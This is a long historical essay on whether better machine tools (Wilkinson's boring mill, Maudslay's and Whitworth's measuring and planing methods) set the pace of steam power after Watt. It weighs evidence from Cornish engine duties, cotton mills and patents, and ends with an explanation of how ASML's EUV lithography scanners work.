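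Nasmyth credited Maudslay with the method of making plates three at a time, first rubbing them together and then finishing them with steel scrapers. In his autobiography of 1883 he wrote that such plates lay on the benches beside Maudslay's workmen. Roe accepted this and thought that Whitworth had refined Maudslay's method.

Nasmyth is a weak witness on this point. He arrived in 1829, after Whitworth had left, so the scraped plates he saw may have been Whitworth's improvement. He was also writing more than fifty years later, and he and Whitworth may have disliked each other, though Cantrell and Cookson call the evidence for that circumstantial. But Nasmyth did not claim that Maudslay had invented the method, which he thought "a very old mechanical 'dodge'".

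Grace's Guide reports a claim, consistent with most of this evidence, that others had already made plates in threes by grinding them together, though less accurately. Grinding powder cuts wherever it collects, whereas a worker with a scraper can choose where to remove metal. Whitworth probably did not invent the three-plate method, but he seems to have made the plates much flatter by scraping them, and he did more than anyone to persuade other engineers to use them.

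Once a workshop had flat plates and a good lathe, it could make other tools. In 1831 Nasmyth left Maudslay's firm with a set of rough castings for one of its large lathes. He finished parts of them on his father's foot-powered lathe, to which he had added a slide rest and a slow drive. He first used the new lathe to make a planing machine that could cut flat surfaces up to three feet long.

### Dividing a circle

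A workshop also needs a way to measure length, and the finest measuring screws depended on instrument makers' skill in dividing circles. Dividing a circle is easier to check than dividing a ruler, because the steps round it must add up to exactly one full turn. If someone steps round the rim with compasses set slightly too wide, the last step overshoots the starting point by the sum of all the errors, so a small error in the setting is easier to see.

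In the mid-1770s Ramsden built a machine for marking the scales of sextants, the instruments sailors used to measure the height of the sun and stars. Its main part was a metal wheel 45 inches across with 2,160 teeth on its rim. A screw meshed with the teeth, and each full turn moved the wheel by one tooth, or a sixth of a degree. A worker fixed the blank scale on top of the wheel, turned the screw by a set amount and cut a line.

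Because the wheel was larger than the scales copied from it, its errors were smaller in the copies. If a tooth was a thousandth of an inch out of place on the rim, 22½ inches from the centre, the angle was wrong by about nine seconds of arc (a second is 1/3,600 of a degree). On a sextant with a radius of eight inches, that error moved a line by less than four ten-thousandths of an inch.

Kelly and Ó Gráda write that sextants made in quantity already had exactly cut scales and adjustment screws by the 1790s. They argue that many industrial advances of the period came from adapting such parts from brass instruments to iron machines.

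### Maudslay's micrometer

Maudslay kept a bench micrometer in his workshop to settle arguments about size, and his men called it the Lord Chancellor, after the country's senior judge. It was about 16 inches long. A screw moved two flat jaws against the object, and a disc on the screw, marked in 100 parts, showed how far it had turned. Watt had built an earlier micrometer by 1780, according to Science Museum Group's *Whitworth Measuring Machine*.

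Nasmyth wrote that it could show differences of a thousandth of an inch, but Cantrell and Cookson say it could be read to a ten-thousandth. Their figure fits the screw, which they say has 100 threads to the inch, because one turn moves the jaw a hundredth of an inch and each mark on the disc is a hundredth of a turn. Nasmyth offered his thousandth only as an example of a difference too small to matter in engineering. The figure may also have come from dividing the main scale's tenths of an inch by a hundred.

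Both figures describe how finely someone could read the instrument, not the size of its errors. The museum's figure, "accurate to six-thousandths of an inch", does seem to describe errors, though the entry gives no source for it. In 1918 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the micrometer and found small errors over short lengths, which it attributed to springiness in the frame. It still judged the micrometer's accuracy extraordinary for its date, which is hard to reconcile with an error of six thousandths, more than the thickness of a sheet of paper.

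It is not certain which instrument the laboratory tested. Science Museum Group's *Maudslay's Lord Chancellor bench micrometer* describes a small instrument that does not work because its wheel has no markings, and suggests it may be a model for a larger one.

### Whitworth's gauges and the millionth of an inch

Whitworth opened his own workshop in Manchester at the end of 1832. He thought workers should judge size by touch rather than by sight. A worker using calipers and a ruler has to decide by eye where an edge falls between two marks, but with a gauge he tries a steel plug in a hole, or a ring over a rod, and feels whether it fits. Whitworth applied the same idea to lengths, using steel bars with flat, parallel ends as standards. The worker put a bar of known length in the measuring machine, noted the setting, and tried the new part in its place.

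The machine is famous because Whitworth claimed that it could measure a millionth of an inch. According to the trade journal Quality Magazine, its main screw had 20 threads to the inch, so one turn of the screw moved the jaw a twentieth of an inch. In *Whitworths micrometer and the length of a metre*, a post on a model engineers' forum, Zan says that one turn of the handwheel moved the jaw a four-thousandth of an inch and that the wheel had 250 marks. Each mark therefore represented a millionth of an inch. If both sources describe the same design, the handwheel drove the screw through gearing of 200 to 1.

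The *sensitivity* of an instrument is the smallest change it can detect, and an instrument can be sensitive without being accurate. A good comparing machine may well respond to a tiny movement of the wheel, but measuring a length correctly to a millionth of an inch also requires a standard bar and a screw accurate to a millionth, and an even temperature. A one-inch steel bar grows by about six millionths of an inch for each degree Fahrenheit. If someone's fingers warmed the bar by one degree more than the standard, the comparison would be wrong by about six times the smallest difference Whitworth said he could detect.

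Science Museum Group's *Micrometer type mechanical comparator*, which describes a machine of 1855, calls the claim exaggerated for this reason and adds that the National Physical Laboratory has disproved it. Ordinary workshops could not use the machine in any case. Science Museum Group's *Whitworth's workshop length measuring machine* describes the version Whitworth made for them in 1871, which measured to a 40,000th of an inch.

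Whitworth's screw threads did more for daily work than his measurements to a millionth of an inch. Before Maudslay, mechanics cut most screws by hand, so each nut fitted only its own bolt and the two had to be marked as a pair. Maudslay made a set of standard threads for his own works, and many copies reached other shops. In 1841 Whitworth proposed one system for the whole country, with the same angle between the sides of every thread and a fixed number of threads per inch for each diameter of bolt. British engineers adopted it within his lifetime, and it became known internationally.

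Whitworth also wanted sizes in decimals. His wire gauges were numbered from 1 to 500, and each number was the size in thousandths of an inch. But each gauge stood for one exact size. Science Museum Group's *Whitworth standard wire gauge* notes that engineers had not yet established the idea of tolerance. A worker used the gauge as a target and judged by feel whether he was close enough.

### How good the figures are

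The table below gives accuracy figures from 1775 to the 1850s. The coins are the ones Boulton and Watt used to describe Wilkinson's boring. The lathe is a large one by Maudslay, now in Michigan. The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* calls it the oldest precision machine tool of industrial capacity in the world.

| Date | What the figure describes | Figure, in inches | Kind of figure |
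|---|---|---|---|
| 1776 | Wilkinson's 50-inch cylinder at Tipton | About 0.045 (a shilling) | Boast, by Boulton |
| 1776 | A 72-inch cylinder for Watt | A little over 0.03 (a sixpence) | Specification, promised by Watt before boring |
| About 1800 | Parts turned on Maudslay's large lathe | "Several thousandths" | Modern estimate by The Henry Ford |
| About 1805 | Smallest division on Maudslay's micrometer | 0.0001 | Specification |
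| About 1805, tested in 1918 | Errors of the same micrometer | "Minute"; no number published in Cantrell and Cookson | Measurement |
| 1830s | Ordinary machinists' work | About 0.03 (1/32) | Modern estimate by Quality Magazine |
| 1855 | Whitworth's comparing machine | 0.000001 | Boast, later disproved |
| 1856–57 | Steps between Whitworth's smaller wire gauges | 0.001 | Specification, with no tolerance |

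The figures in the table measure different things, so they don't show that accuracy improved 45,000 times in eighty years. The first is the error in a cylinder wider than a man's shoulders, while the millionth is a mark on a handwheel. The table gives no number for the only formal test it lists.

The fairest comparison is between the Tipton cylinder and the parts from Maudslay's lathe, since both figures describe finished work. If "several thousandths" means about 0.005 inch, the error fell to a ninth in about 25 years. But the parts were much smaller, because the lathe could turn nothing wider than about 12 inches. On a part of that width, 0.005 inch is one part in 2,400, compared with about one in 1,100 at Tipton. In proportion to size, Maudslay's largest parts were only about twice as accurate as Wilkinson's cylinder, if Boulton's claim about the shilling was true.

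## Whether better tools set the pace of steam power after Watt

By the 1850s Whitworth's machines in Manchester could finish iron parts far more accurately than Wilkinson had bored Watt's cylinders, and steam engines powered mines, mills, ships and railways. World History Encyclopedia's *The Steam Engine in the British Industrial Revolution* describes how steam engines drove the metalworking machines that made better and stronger parts for later engines. If steam power grew this way, a shortage of good tools could have held it back at any time after 1776.

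If better tools set the pace of steam power after Watt, engines should have become better, cheaper or more common soon after each new tool came into use. Engine builders should also have been among the toolmakers' main customers.

### Shaping iron by hand

After 1776 an engine builder could get a well-bored cylinder, but workers still shaped most other iron parts by hand. Kelly and Ó Gráda point out that hand shaping was slow and expensive and left the parts uneven, so builders avoided iron where they could. An early Watt engine had a wooden beam and a mostly wooden frame, and the shafts and gears that carried power through a mill were also wooden. Spinning machines had brass gears, which wore out quickly.

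Flat surfaces were a particular problem. Many nineteenth-century engines controlled their steam with a slide valve, a shallow iron box that moves back and forth over a flat face with openings in it. Steam pressure holds the box against the face. A hollow in either surface lets steam escape to the exhaust on every stroke without pushing the piston.

Richard Roberts, a former quarryman, worked for Maudslay from 1814 to 1816 and built a planing machine in 1817, according to Cantrell and Cookson. In a planing machine, the workman clamps the iron to a table that slides back and forth beneath a cutter. The cutter removes a narrow strip on each pass, then moves sideways for the next. The finished surface is about as straight as the table's guides, so nobody has to find high spots and file them down.

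Kelly and Ó Gráda report that chipping and filing a large flat part by hand cost 12 shillings a square foot, 144 times the penny it cost to plane it. A fitter on 30 shillings for a six-day week would have taken about two and a half days to earn 12 shillings. The figures seem to cover only labour, not the price of the machine.

The saving on a whole engine was much smaller. Suppose a £300 engine had ten square feet of flat surface. Finishing it by hand would have cost £6, or 2 per cent of the price, and a planing machine would have saved nearly all of that. The saving was worth having, but a price cut of 2 per cent would not have brought in many new customers. The planing machine probably mattered to engines more for making flat surfaces reliable than for making them cheaper.

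Smiles recorded a former workman's recollection that Matthew Murray, who built steam engines in Leeds, had a planing machine by 1814. The workman said Murray used it on his engines' valves and kept it locked in a small room. If he remembered correctly, a steam engine maker was planing metal by machine about three years before Roberts.

### Pulley blocks and a paddle shaft

The most famous early set of machine tools made pulley blocks, the wooden cases with grooved wheels that guided the ropes of sailing ships. The Royal Navy used about 100,000 of them a year. In the early 1800s Maudslay built more than forty machines for Portsmouth dockyard to designs by the engineer Marc Isambard Brunel, with Samuel Bentham's backing. Each machine did one job, such as sawing the wood, drilling it or cutting the wheel slot. A steam engine drove them, and by the usual account ten unskilled men did the work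 of 110 skilled ones.

The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk thought the Portsmouth machines had little or no influence on British manufacturing in general. Kelly and Ó Gráda object that Maudslay built them and that Habakkuk never mentions him. Their objection is fair, because Maudslay went on to train many of the leading toolmakers. But the machines mainly cut wood, and few other customers wanted a hundred thousand identical pulleys. Portsmouth is therefore weak evidence that machines improved steam engines, though it is good evidence that they could replace craftsmen.

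In 1839 the builders of the steamship *Great Britain* wanted an iron paddle shaft too thick for any forge in the country to hammer. James Nasmyth sketched a steam hammer, in which steam lifted a heavy iron block and then let it fall on the hot metal. Here an engine did have to wait for a tool, though the limit was the force of the blow rather than accuracy. The owners then gave the ship a propeller instead of paddles, so they never needed the shaft.

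### How much an engine builder needed

Evidence from the United States, where machine tools arrived later, is mixed. *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson, 2010) finds that American firms had practically no machine tools in 1820. Some textile machine makers and gun factories had lathes, but machinists in Philadelphia did not know of them, and nobody in the country had a planing machine. Thomson argues that this lack of tools slowed the mechanisation of textiles and engine building.

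Brown (1999) writes in *Product Design Choices in American Capital Goods Industries* that the engines of the 1830s took little special equipment or expertise to build. Small blacksmiths' and machine shops built them alongside large works, partly because a finished engine was expensive to transport. By 1838 every state had steam engines, and Pennsylvania alone had 383.

The two accounts are compatible if tools limited the quality of engines more than their number. A country smith could build a simple engine that leaked a little and burned too much wood, and a sawmill with free offcuts could afford to run it. Thomson's opening survey does not measure how much American engines improved once the lathes and planing machines arrived, and without that measurement the argument for tools is incomplete.

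### Marx and Rosenberg on machines that make machines

*'Glorious Times'* (MacLeod and Nuvolari, 2009) summarises the argument of *Capital*, in which Karl Marx made machine-making central to his account of modern industry. Marx defined a machine as a device that, once in motion, does with its tools what a worker used to do with similar tools, whether a person, a water wheel or a steam engine drives it. He argued that industry could at first grow only as fast as craftsmen could build these machines by hand. Once machines made other machines, industry could "stand on its own feet" and sustain its own growth.

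Marx wrote that machinery had made a growing share of England's machine tools only since about 1850. If he was right, steam power spread for three-quarters of a century after Watt's first sale while craftsmen still made most of these tools by hand. His theory therefore explains the years after 1850 better than the years before.

The American economist Nathan Rosenberg took up the argument in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963). At first the people who used machines also built them. As demand grew, some firms began to build machines for others, and later a few of these specialised in machine tools. Rosenberg quotes Marx's remark that there were steam engines before anyone worked only at making them, just as people wore clothes before there were tailors.

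Rosenberg contributed the idea of *technological convergence*. Guns, looms, bicycles and steam engines have little in common as products, but their makers all need to turn, bore, plane, drill and grind metal. A toolmaker who solves a problem for one industry can sell the solution to the others with minor changes. In America the first Columbia bicycles were made in a corner of a sewing machine factory in 1878, and lathes developed to form bicycle wheel hubs were later used to make crankpins for steam locomotives.

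Those cases are American and later than 1850, but something similar happened earlier in Manchester. Roberts made power looms, spinning machines, machine tools and locomotives. Cantrell and Cookson's book includes his *Hibernia*, a locomotive sent to the Dublin and Kingston Railway in 1834. If cotton manufacturers paid to develop the planing machine, locomotive builders could use it without paying for its development again. An industry can benefit from a tool in this way even if it was not short of it before.

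### The engines of the eighteenth century

Steam power spread widely before any of the new tools except the boring mill. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) gives an estimate of 2,500 engines built in Britain during the eighteenth century, nearly twice an earlier count of 1,330. The main source is a database that the historian John Kanefsky compiled over forty years. Kanefsky records only the first building of each engine, so the total is higher than the number at work in any one year. *Steam Engines of England 1706-1803 GIS shapefile documentation* (Satchell) lists 2,175 for England, including some that may never have existed.

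The Map Archive's *Steam Engines in England c. 1800* lists 616 Newcomen engines and 479 Watt engines installed between 1775 and 1800. The Watt figure may be slightly high, since the historian Jennifer Tann later counted 451. On either count, more buyers chose the older design while Wilkinson's accurate cylinders were available. The Newcomen engine remained competitive mostly in the north-east and the west Midlands, where coal was cheap.

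Boring capacity does not seem to have limited Watt's sales. The firm sold about 19 engines a year on average. The big mill at Soho could have bored about 13 very large cylinders a year, and most engines were smaller, so two such mills would have covered the whole trade.

Until 1800 Watt's exclusive rights did limit who could build his engine, and at what price. According to *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, engine building then became far more competitive, and firms such as Fenton, Murray and Wood of Leeds could compete openly with Boulton and Watt. This Murray was the man with the locked planing machine, but the change in competition needed no new tool.

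Weak demand may have mattered more than either tools or patents. Economists have estimated the value of steam by asking what the same work would have cost with water and wind. Nick von Tunzelmann, as Bottomley reports, found that replacing every stationary engine in Britain in 1800 would have cost only about 0.2 per cent of national income. Nicholas Crafts put the saving from steam at 0.3 per cent for 1830–50 and 1.2 per cent for 1850–70. Both blamed low-pressure engines, which were expensive to run because they burned a lot of coal for the work they did.

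Bottomley thinks these estimates are too low. They assume that a factory could always use water or wind instead, but he found industrial processes even in rural Suffolk that only steam could power. They also depend on government returns that missed many engines. In 1870 factory inspectors recorded three silk manufacturers in Suffolk, with 630 workers, while the census of 1871 found 1,708 people in the trade. Bottomley makes a good case that steam mattered more than the estimates imply, but his argument is not evidence that bad tools kept the number of engines down.

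### Cornish engines and the price of coal

Cornwall has the best record of how engines improved, because its mine owners watched their fuel closely. Watt measured an engine by its *duty*, the number of pounds of water it raised one foot for each bushel of coal. *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* records that Smeaton tested fifteen engines at Newcastle in 1769 and found an average duty of 5.59 million. In 1793 seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall averaged 19.57 million, three and a half times as much. A bushel of coal gives off heat equal to very roughly 900 million foot-pounds, so even Watt's engines turned only about 2 per cent of it into useful work.

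According to the same treatise, the average was considerably lower in 1798, when a committee of five settled a dispute about the engines' performance. The tools for making cylinders had not become worse in those five years. However, the committee examined a different group of engines, and Boulton and Watt's fees depended on the result, so the parties had reason to dispute the measurements. *British engineering skills in the age of steam* (Kitsikopoulos, 2017) used fuel consumption to trace engineering skill from 1706 to Watt's time and also found uneven progress.

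Around 1811 the owners of the main Cornish mines arranged for Captain Joel Lean to inspect their engines and publish a monthly report. The reports gave each engine's size, load, coal consumption and duty. Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the Expansion of the Engineering Industry*, considers them a good source for measuring performance. The average duty was roughly 20 million in 1813, nearly 29 million in 1820 and more than 45 million by the mid-1830s.

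The main change was in how engineers used the steam. They raised its pressure, let it into the cylinder for only part of the stroke, then shut the valve and let the steam already inside expand and push the piston the rest of the way. Steam that fills a volume *V* at pressure *p* does work of *pV* on the piston. If it then expands to *n* times that volume, with its pressure falling in proportion, it does further work of *pV* × ln *n*. The total is

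*pV* (1 + ln *n*)

With fourfold expansion, each pound of steam does about 2.4 times (1 + ln 4) as much work as it would with no expansion. Real engines gained less, because some steam condensed on the cylinder walls and the condenser never held a perfect vacuum.

Watt knew of the principle of expansion and calculated that it would raise the duty of his engines from 19 or 20 million to 26 million. Lean, quoted on Grace's Guide, could find no record of any engine achieving this. Watt's steam was too weak to gain much from expansion. If steam at 15 pounds per square inch expands to four times its volume, its pressure falls below 4 pounds, which is barely more than the pressure left in the condenser. Steam that starts at 45 pounds and expands by the same amount still has a pressure of more than 11 pounds. From 1796 the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick showed how to make small cylindrical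 boilers and engines that worked with steam this strong.

Better workmanship should have helped here, because a leak wastes a larger share of the steam when an engine uses expansion. If the valve shuts after a quarter of the stroke, no new steam enters for the other three-quarters, but steam keeps leaking at a rate proportional to its pressure. At the same speed, a gap of a given size therefore wastes about 2.4 times as large a share of the steam as it would in an engine without expansion. A cylinder accurate enough for Watt's engine might have lost much of the benefit of expansion.

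That is a reason to think that accuracy mattered, but the dates and places do not show that better tools caused the rise. The average duty had gone up by nearly half by 1820, when few people outside a few workshops had seen a planing machine. The historian D. S. L. Cardwell, whom MacLeod and Nuvolari quote, observed that Cornwall was not a centre of machine tool making. Its engineers could have bought tools from elsewhere, and its founders must have had good boring mills to make large cylinders. But if new tools had driven the improvement, it is odd that it went furthest in a district that was not a centre for making them.

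*Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) treats the Cornish engine as a case of collective invention, in which rival engineers build on one another's published results instead of keeping their methods secret. Lean's reports let any mine captain see which engine performed best and ask its engineer why. Some improvements, such as wrapping the cylinder and pipes to keep the heat in, needed no accurate machining.

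Trevithick also built a high-pressure engine that released its used steam into the air. According to Nuvolari, in *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*, it tended to burn about 25 per cent more coal than Watt's low-pressure engine. But it was small and cheap to install because it had no condenser, air pump or beam. Trevithick reduced the cost mainly by leaving parts out, rather than by using better tools to make the same parts more cheaply.

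### Cotton mills bought the tools

Kelly and Ó Gráda argue that British engineers developed nearly every important type of machine tool between 1820 and 1840, largely to make iron textile machinery with interchangeable parts. Britain had 150,000 power looms in cotton by the late 1830s and 250,000 by 1850, with another 50,000 in worsted and wool. Each was one of many nearly identical machines, with iron gears and moving parts that wore out. Replacing a part would have stopped a loom for much longer if a fitter had to file the new one into place.

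The planing machine saved far more in this trade. If each of 150,000 looms had just one square foot of flat iron to finish, the work would have cost £90,000 by hand and £625 by machine.

The location of the toolmakers supports Kelly and Ó Gráda. Cardwell listed Glasgow, Leeds, Bradford, Manchester and London as the centres of the early nineteenth-century tool industry, and all but London were textile towns. Birmingham, the home of Boulton and Watt, was not on the list. He suggested that there must have been far more textile machines than steam engines, though he had no statistics for either. The figures above support him, since there were 150,000 looms in the late 1830s and only about 2,500 steam engines were built in the whole eighteenth century.

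Demand from cotton also led engineers to specialise. Peter Ewart, who had worked on the Soho boring mill, said in 1824 that Manchester's spindle makers had once made several kinds of spindle but that each master now made only one. Few steam engine builders could have specialised so narrowly, because they sold engines in ones and twos.

Some machine tools were developed outside the cotton industry. In the 1820s and early 1830s Charles Babbage tried to build a mechanical calculator, the Difference Engine, which needed large numbers of very accurate brass parts. Joseph Clement made them and employed Whitworth for a time. In 1855 the president of the Royal Society said that improvements in tools had repaid the country "many times over" for what it had spent on the machine. Kelly and Ó Gráda add that engineers such as Nasmyth and Fairbairn agreed. So although the Difference Engine was never finished,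 it may have done more to improve machine tools than most steam engines did.

Textile machinery also increased demand for steam power, since a mill that replaced weavers with power looms needed something to drive them. MacLeod and Nuvolari cite Akos Paulinyi's argument that historians often reverse cause and effect when they say steam drove mechanisation. In 1850 textile factories had more than a third of Britain's steam horsepower, about 108,000 of an estimated 300,000. By increasing the supply of textile machinery, better tools could have sped up the spread of steam even if they did nothing to improve the engine.

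### Patents, jobs and small workshops

MacLeod and Nuvolari counted British patents by subject. Machinery and engines accounted for 18 per cent of all patents in the 1780s, 34 per cent in the 1830s and 29 per cent in the 1840s. Steam engines were the largest group in this category in every decade. They made up between 4 and 5 per cent of all patents until 1820, 9 per cent in the 1820s and 11 per cent in the 1830s.

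Steam patents rose as the new tools spread, but the tools may not have caused the rise. Inventors took out more patents of every kind in those years, railways gave them a new reason to improve engines, and the patent count does not distinguish the inventions that depended on better machining.

Patents are an even poorer guide to the tools. MacLeod and Nuvolari found only 152 machine tool patents between 1617 and 1852, few of them from before 1840, while the percentages above work out to about 970 steam engine patents between 1780 and 1849 alone. Yet the main machine tools date from before 1840, so their makers must often have done without patents, like many of the mechanics whom Meisenzahl and Mokyr studied. Some may have relied on secrecy instead, as Murray did with his locked room.

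In 1851 mechanical engineering employed only 3.2 per cent of workers in manufacturing. MacLeod and Nuvolari find it remarkable that so small an industry accounted for nearly 30 per cent of patents. The comparison somewhat overstates the engineers' contribution, because the patents are grouped by subject and many came from people who used the machines. Lace manufacturers and others in their trade, for instance, held 81 per cent of the patents for lace machinery. Engine and toolmakers, however, took out most of the patents in their own fields.

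The industry was also growing faster than any other, at 9.4 per cent a year between 1841 and 1851. Of its 677 firms in the 1851 census, 457 had fewer than ten men and only 14 had more than 350. A skilled mechanic could start a firm in a single room with a few machine tools he had built himself, as Maudslay and Whitworth did.

If people could start a business with tools they had built themselves, tools were probably not very scarce, at least simple ones. MacLeod and Nuvolari traced who had worked for whom among the leading firms and found that Maudslay's workshop had produced more founders than any other. They concluded that new firms let the industry grow "unchecked by bottlenecks and shortages". Knowing who trained whom doesn't tell us how long customers waited for an engine, so the conclusion is stronger than the evidence. It does fit the optimism of Nasmyth, a new toolmaker with a factory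 to fill, who wrote in July 1836 that "These are indeed glorious times for the engineers".

### The lock-out of 1852

Accuracy was only one reason for buying machine tools. Skilled metalworkers insisted on seven-year apprenticeships, and many employers thought these workers were overpaid and too ready to strike. A self-acting machine, which moved the cutter by itself, let an employer replace a craftsman with a cheaper labourer.

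In 1851 the metalworkers' trade clubs formed a national union, the Amalgamated Society of Engineers, and the next year the major employers locked skilled men out until they gave in. Kelly and Ó Gráda see the lock-out as, in some ways, the end of craft skill as a driver of British industry. They add that having few skilled mechanics was less of a disadvantage to a country once machine tools were for sale, citing how quickly France and Germany began building locomotives.

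The lock-out is good evidence that tools were replacing skill by mid-century. It also suggests that the replacement was far from complete, since employers would have had little reason to close their works over men they no longer needed. This mattered for steam power because a machine could ease a shortage of skilled people. Boulton had struggled to borrow even one skilled man in 1791, but an engine builder in 1850 could buy a planing machine from Whitworth.

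### Which came first

The table lists the main changes in steam engines alongside the state of machine tools at the time. The dates can rule out some causes, but a tool that came before an improvement did not necessarily cause it.

| Date | Steam engines | Machine tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1776 | Watt's first engine for a customer | Wilkinson's boring mill, from 1775 |
| About 1800 | Trevithick's compact high-pressure engine | Maudslay's first screw-cutting lathes, still rare |
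| 1813–20 | Average Cornish duty rises from about 20 to 29 million | Boring mills common; planing machines in a few workshops |
| 1820 to mid-1830s | Average Cornish duty passes 45 million | Planing, slotting and gear-cutting machines spread, mainly in textile towns |
| 1830s | Manchester firms build locomotives | Roberts uses standard templates and gauges |
| 1850–70 | Steam power in use roughly quadruples | Machine tools widely available |

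Before about 1820, accurate boring was the only advance in tools that clearly preceded and contributed to a gain in engines. High-pressure steam, expansive working and the first half of the improvement in Cornish engines all arrived before the new tools were common. After 1820 tools and engines improved together, so the dates don't show whether better tools caused the gains in engines.

The argument that better tools set the pace is stronger for locomotives than for any other engine of the period. A locomotive had to be light, work at high pressure without a condenser, and survive constant shaking. A railway also wanted several that could share spare parts. But Trevithick ran a steam locomotive on rails in 1804, before the planing machine existed, and it was too heavy for the track. Better tools probably helped firms make locomotives in quantity and keep them running, while stronger rails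 and better boilers made them practical.

Steam power grew fastest after the tools had become common. The estimates that Bottomley collects rise from about 40,000 nominal horsepower in England in 1800 to 300,000 in Britain in 1850, or roughly 4 per cent a year. In a different unit, which reflects an engine's true output, the total rose from about 500,000 in 1850 to just over two million in 1870, or more than 7 per cent a year. The figure for 1850 is a guess by its own author's admission, but he meant it as an upper limit, so the real acceleration may have been sharper. The timing would fit if cheap, accurate tools had removed an obstacle, but also if engines that burned less coal had won customers whom the older ones could not.

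Steam power created demand for tools, but mostly for boring mills. MacLeod and Nuvolari say that foundries developed boring machines in the eighteenth century mainly for steam engine cylinders and cannon. Murray's planing machine and Nasmyth's hammer are smaller, later examples. The cotton industry was the larger customer for the lathes, planing machines and gear cutters of 1820 to 1840, and engine builders mostly adopted tools that other customers had paid for.

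## The most demanding machine in a chip factory

The closest modern counterpart to Wilkinson's boring mill is probably the EUV scanner, which prints the finest layers of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026) describes a machine the size of a double-decker bus that has more than 100,000 parts and costs up to about $400 million. The German optics company Zeiss makes the mirrors.

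A chip is a stack of thin patterned layers built on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. To make a layer, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern of light onto it, a step called *lithography*. With the usual kind of film, a developer then washes away the parts the light hit and leaves the rest as a stencil. Other machines cut into the wafer or add material through the gaps. According to Silicon Almanac's *Writing with light*, a chip goes through this cycle several tens of times.

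### How small the features can be

The pattern comes from a mask, a plate that carries a larger version of it. Fine lines on the mask spread the light out sideways, and finer lines spread it more. If the optics miss the light that has spread, the image loses its lines and becomes an even glow. A machine can therefore print finer lines if its optics collect light over a wider angle, or if it uses a shorter wavelength, which spreads less. ASML gives the rule as:

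smallest feature = *k*₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The *numerical aperture* measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor *k*₁ depends on the rest of the process, including the film and the angles at which light strikes the mask. Its physical lower limit is 0.25.

ASML's best machines before EUV use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With a numerical aperture of 1.35, they print features of 38 nanometres, a *k*₁ of about 0.27. *k*₁ could hardly be lowered further, so a large improvement needed a shorter wavelength.

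EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With a *k*₁ of 0.33 and a numerical aperture of 0.33, the smallest feature is 0.33 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or 13.5 nanometres. ASML's newer machines, which it calls High NA, have an aperture of 0.55, which gives 8.1 nanometres. *Status and outlook of EUV optics at ZEISS* (Kaumanns, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) gives Zeiss's own figures, which are almost identical: 13 nanometres for the first machine, with a *k*₁ of 0.32, and 8 for the second, with a *k*₁ of 0.33. Chipmakers' product names, such as "2 nm", label a generation and do not describe the size of anything on the chip.

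EUV light can print finer lines than any scanner does. *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (2024) describes an experiment at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, in which researchers split an EUV beam in two and used mirrors to make the halves overlap, forming a regular series of bright and dark stripes. The method needs no complicated optics, but it can print only regular patterns. A scanner's mirrors have to be so accurate because they must reproduce on the wafer any pattern a chip designer puts on the mask.

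### From a tin droplet to the wafer

The light comes from molten tin. ASML's *Light & lasers* describes a generator that fires tin droplets about 25 thousandths of a millimetre across into the source at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a much stronger pulse then turns the pancake into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. It reaches about 220,000 °C, according to Zeiss's *The light behind the digital age*.

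ASML says this happens 50,000 times a second, so the droplets are only 1.4 millimetres apart. Zeiss gives 60,000, perhaps for a newer source. A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* explains that stray tin would damage the collector, so a flow of gas turns the tin into gaseous compounds and carries it away. A collector typically lasts well over a year.

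Glass absorbs EUV light, and so does less than a millimetre of air, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Bare glass reflects almost no EUV light, so Zeiss coats each mirror with up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between layers reflects a little of the light. A pair of layers is about 7 nanometres thick, roughly half the wavelength, so the waves reflected from successive pairs are in step and reinforce one another. The best mirrors reflect about 70 per cent of the light.

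In the 0.33 machine, the light bounces off four mirrors that shape the beam, then the mask, then six projection mirrors that form the image. If each surface reflected 70 per cent, about 2 per cent of the light entering the scanner would reach the wafer. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026) says the usual projection mirrors alone pass under 15 per cent, which is consistent with the 12 per cent that six such mirrors would pass, and proposes a design with only two mirrors.

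These losses also make errors harder to correct. The designer of a DUV machine can use dozens of lenses and arrange them so that their faults cancel out. Each extra mirror in an EUV machine would lose another 30 per cent of the light, so the machine has to rely on a few very good ones.

The mask is also a mirror, patterned with a material that absorbs EUV light. The projection mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its width and height, so an area of 104 by 132 millimetres on the mask becomes a field of 26 by 33 millimetres on the wafer. Migura (2019), in *Optics for EUV Lithography*, a presentation for Zeiss, calculates that one field holds five trillion spots 13 nanometres wide.

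Because the mask is a mirror, the beams travelling to and from it must not overlap. When Zeiss raised the numerical aperture, both beams became wider. Tilting them further apart would make the mask's absorbing material cast longer shadows, which reduces the image's contrast. Zeiss instead made the High NA optics shrink the pattern eight times in the scanning direction and four times across it, which keeps the beams narrow where they would otherwise overlap. As a result, each exposure covers only half the usual area.

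The scanner prints each field through a narrow slit of light. The mask and wafer move past the slit in opposite directions, with the mask moving four times as fast in the 0.33 machine. The wafer then moves on to the next field. A wafer has almost 100 fields, according to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*. The table under the wafer floats on magnets, and sensors measure its position 20,000 times a second to within about 0.06 nanometres, less than a third of the width of a silicon atom.

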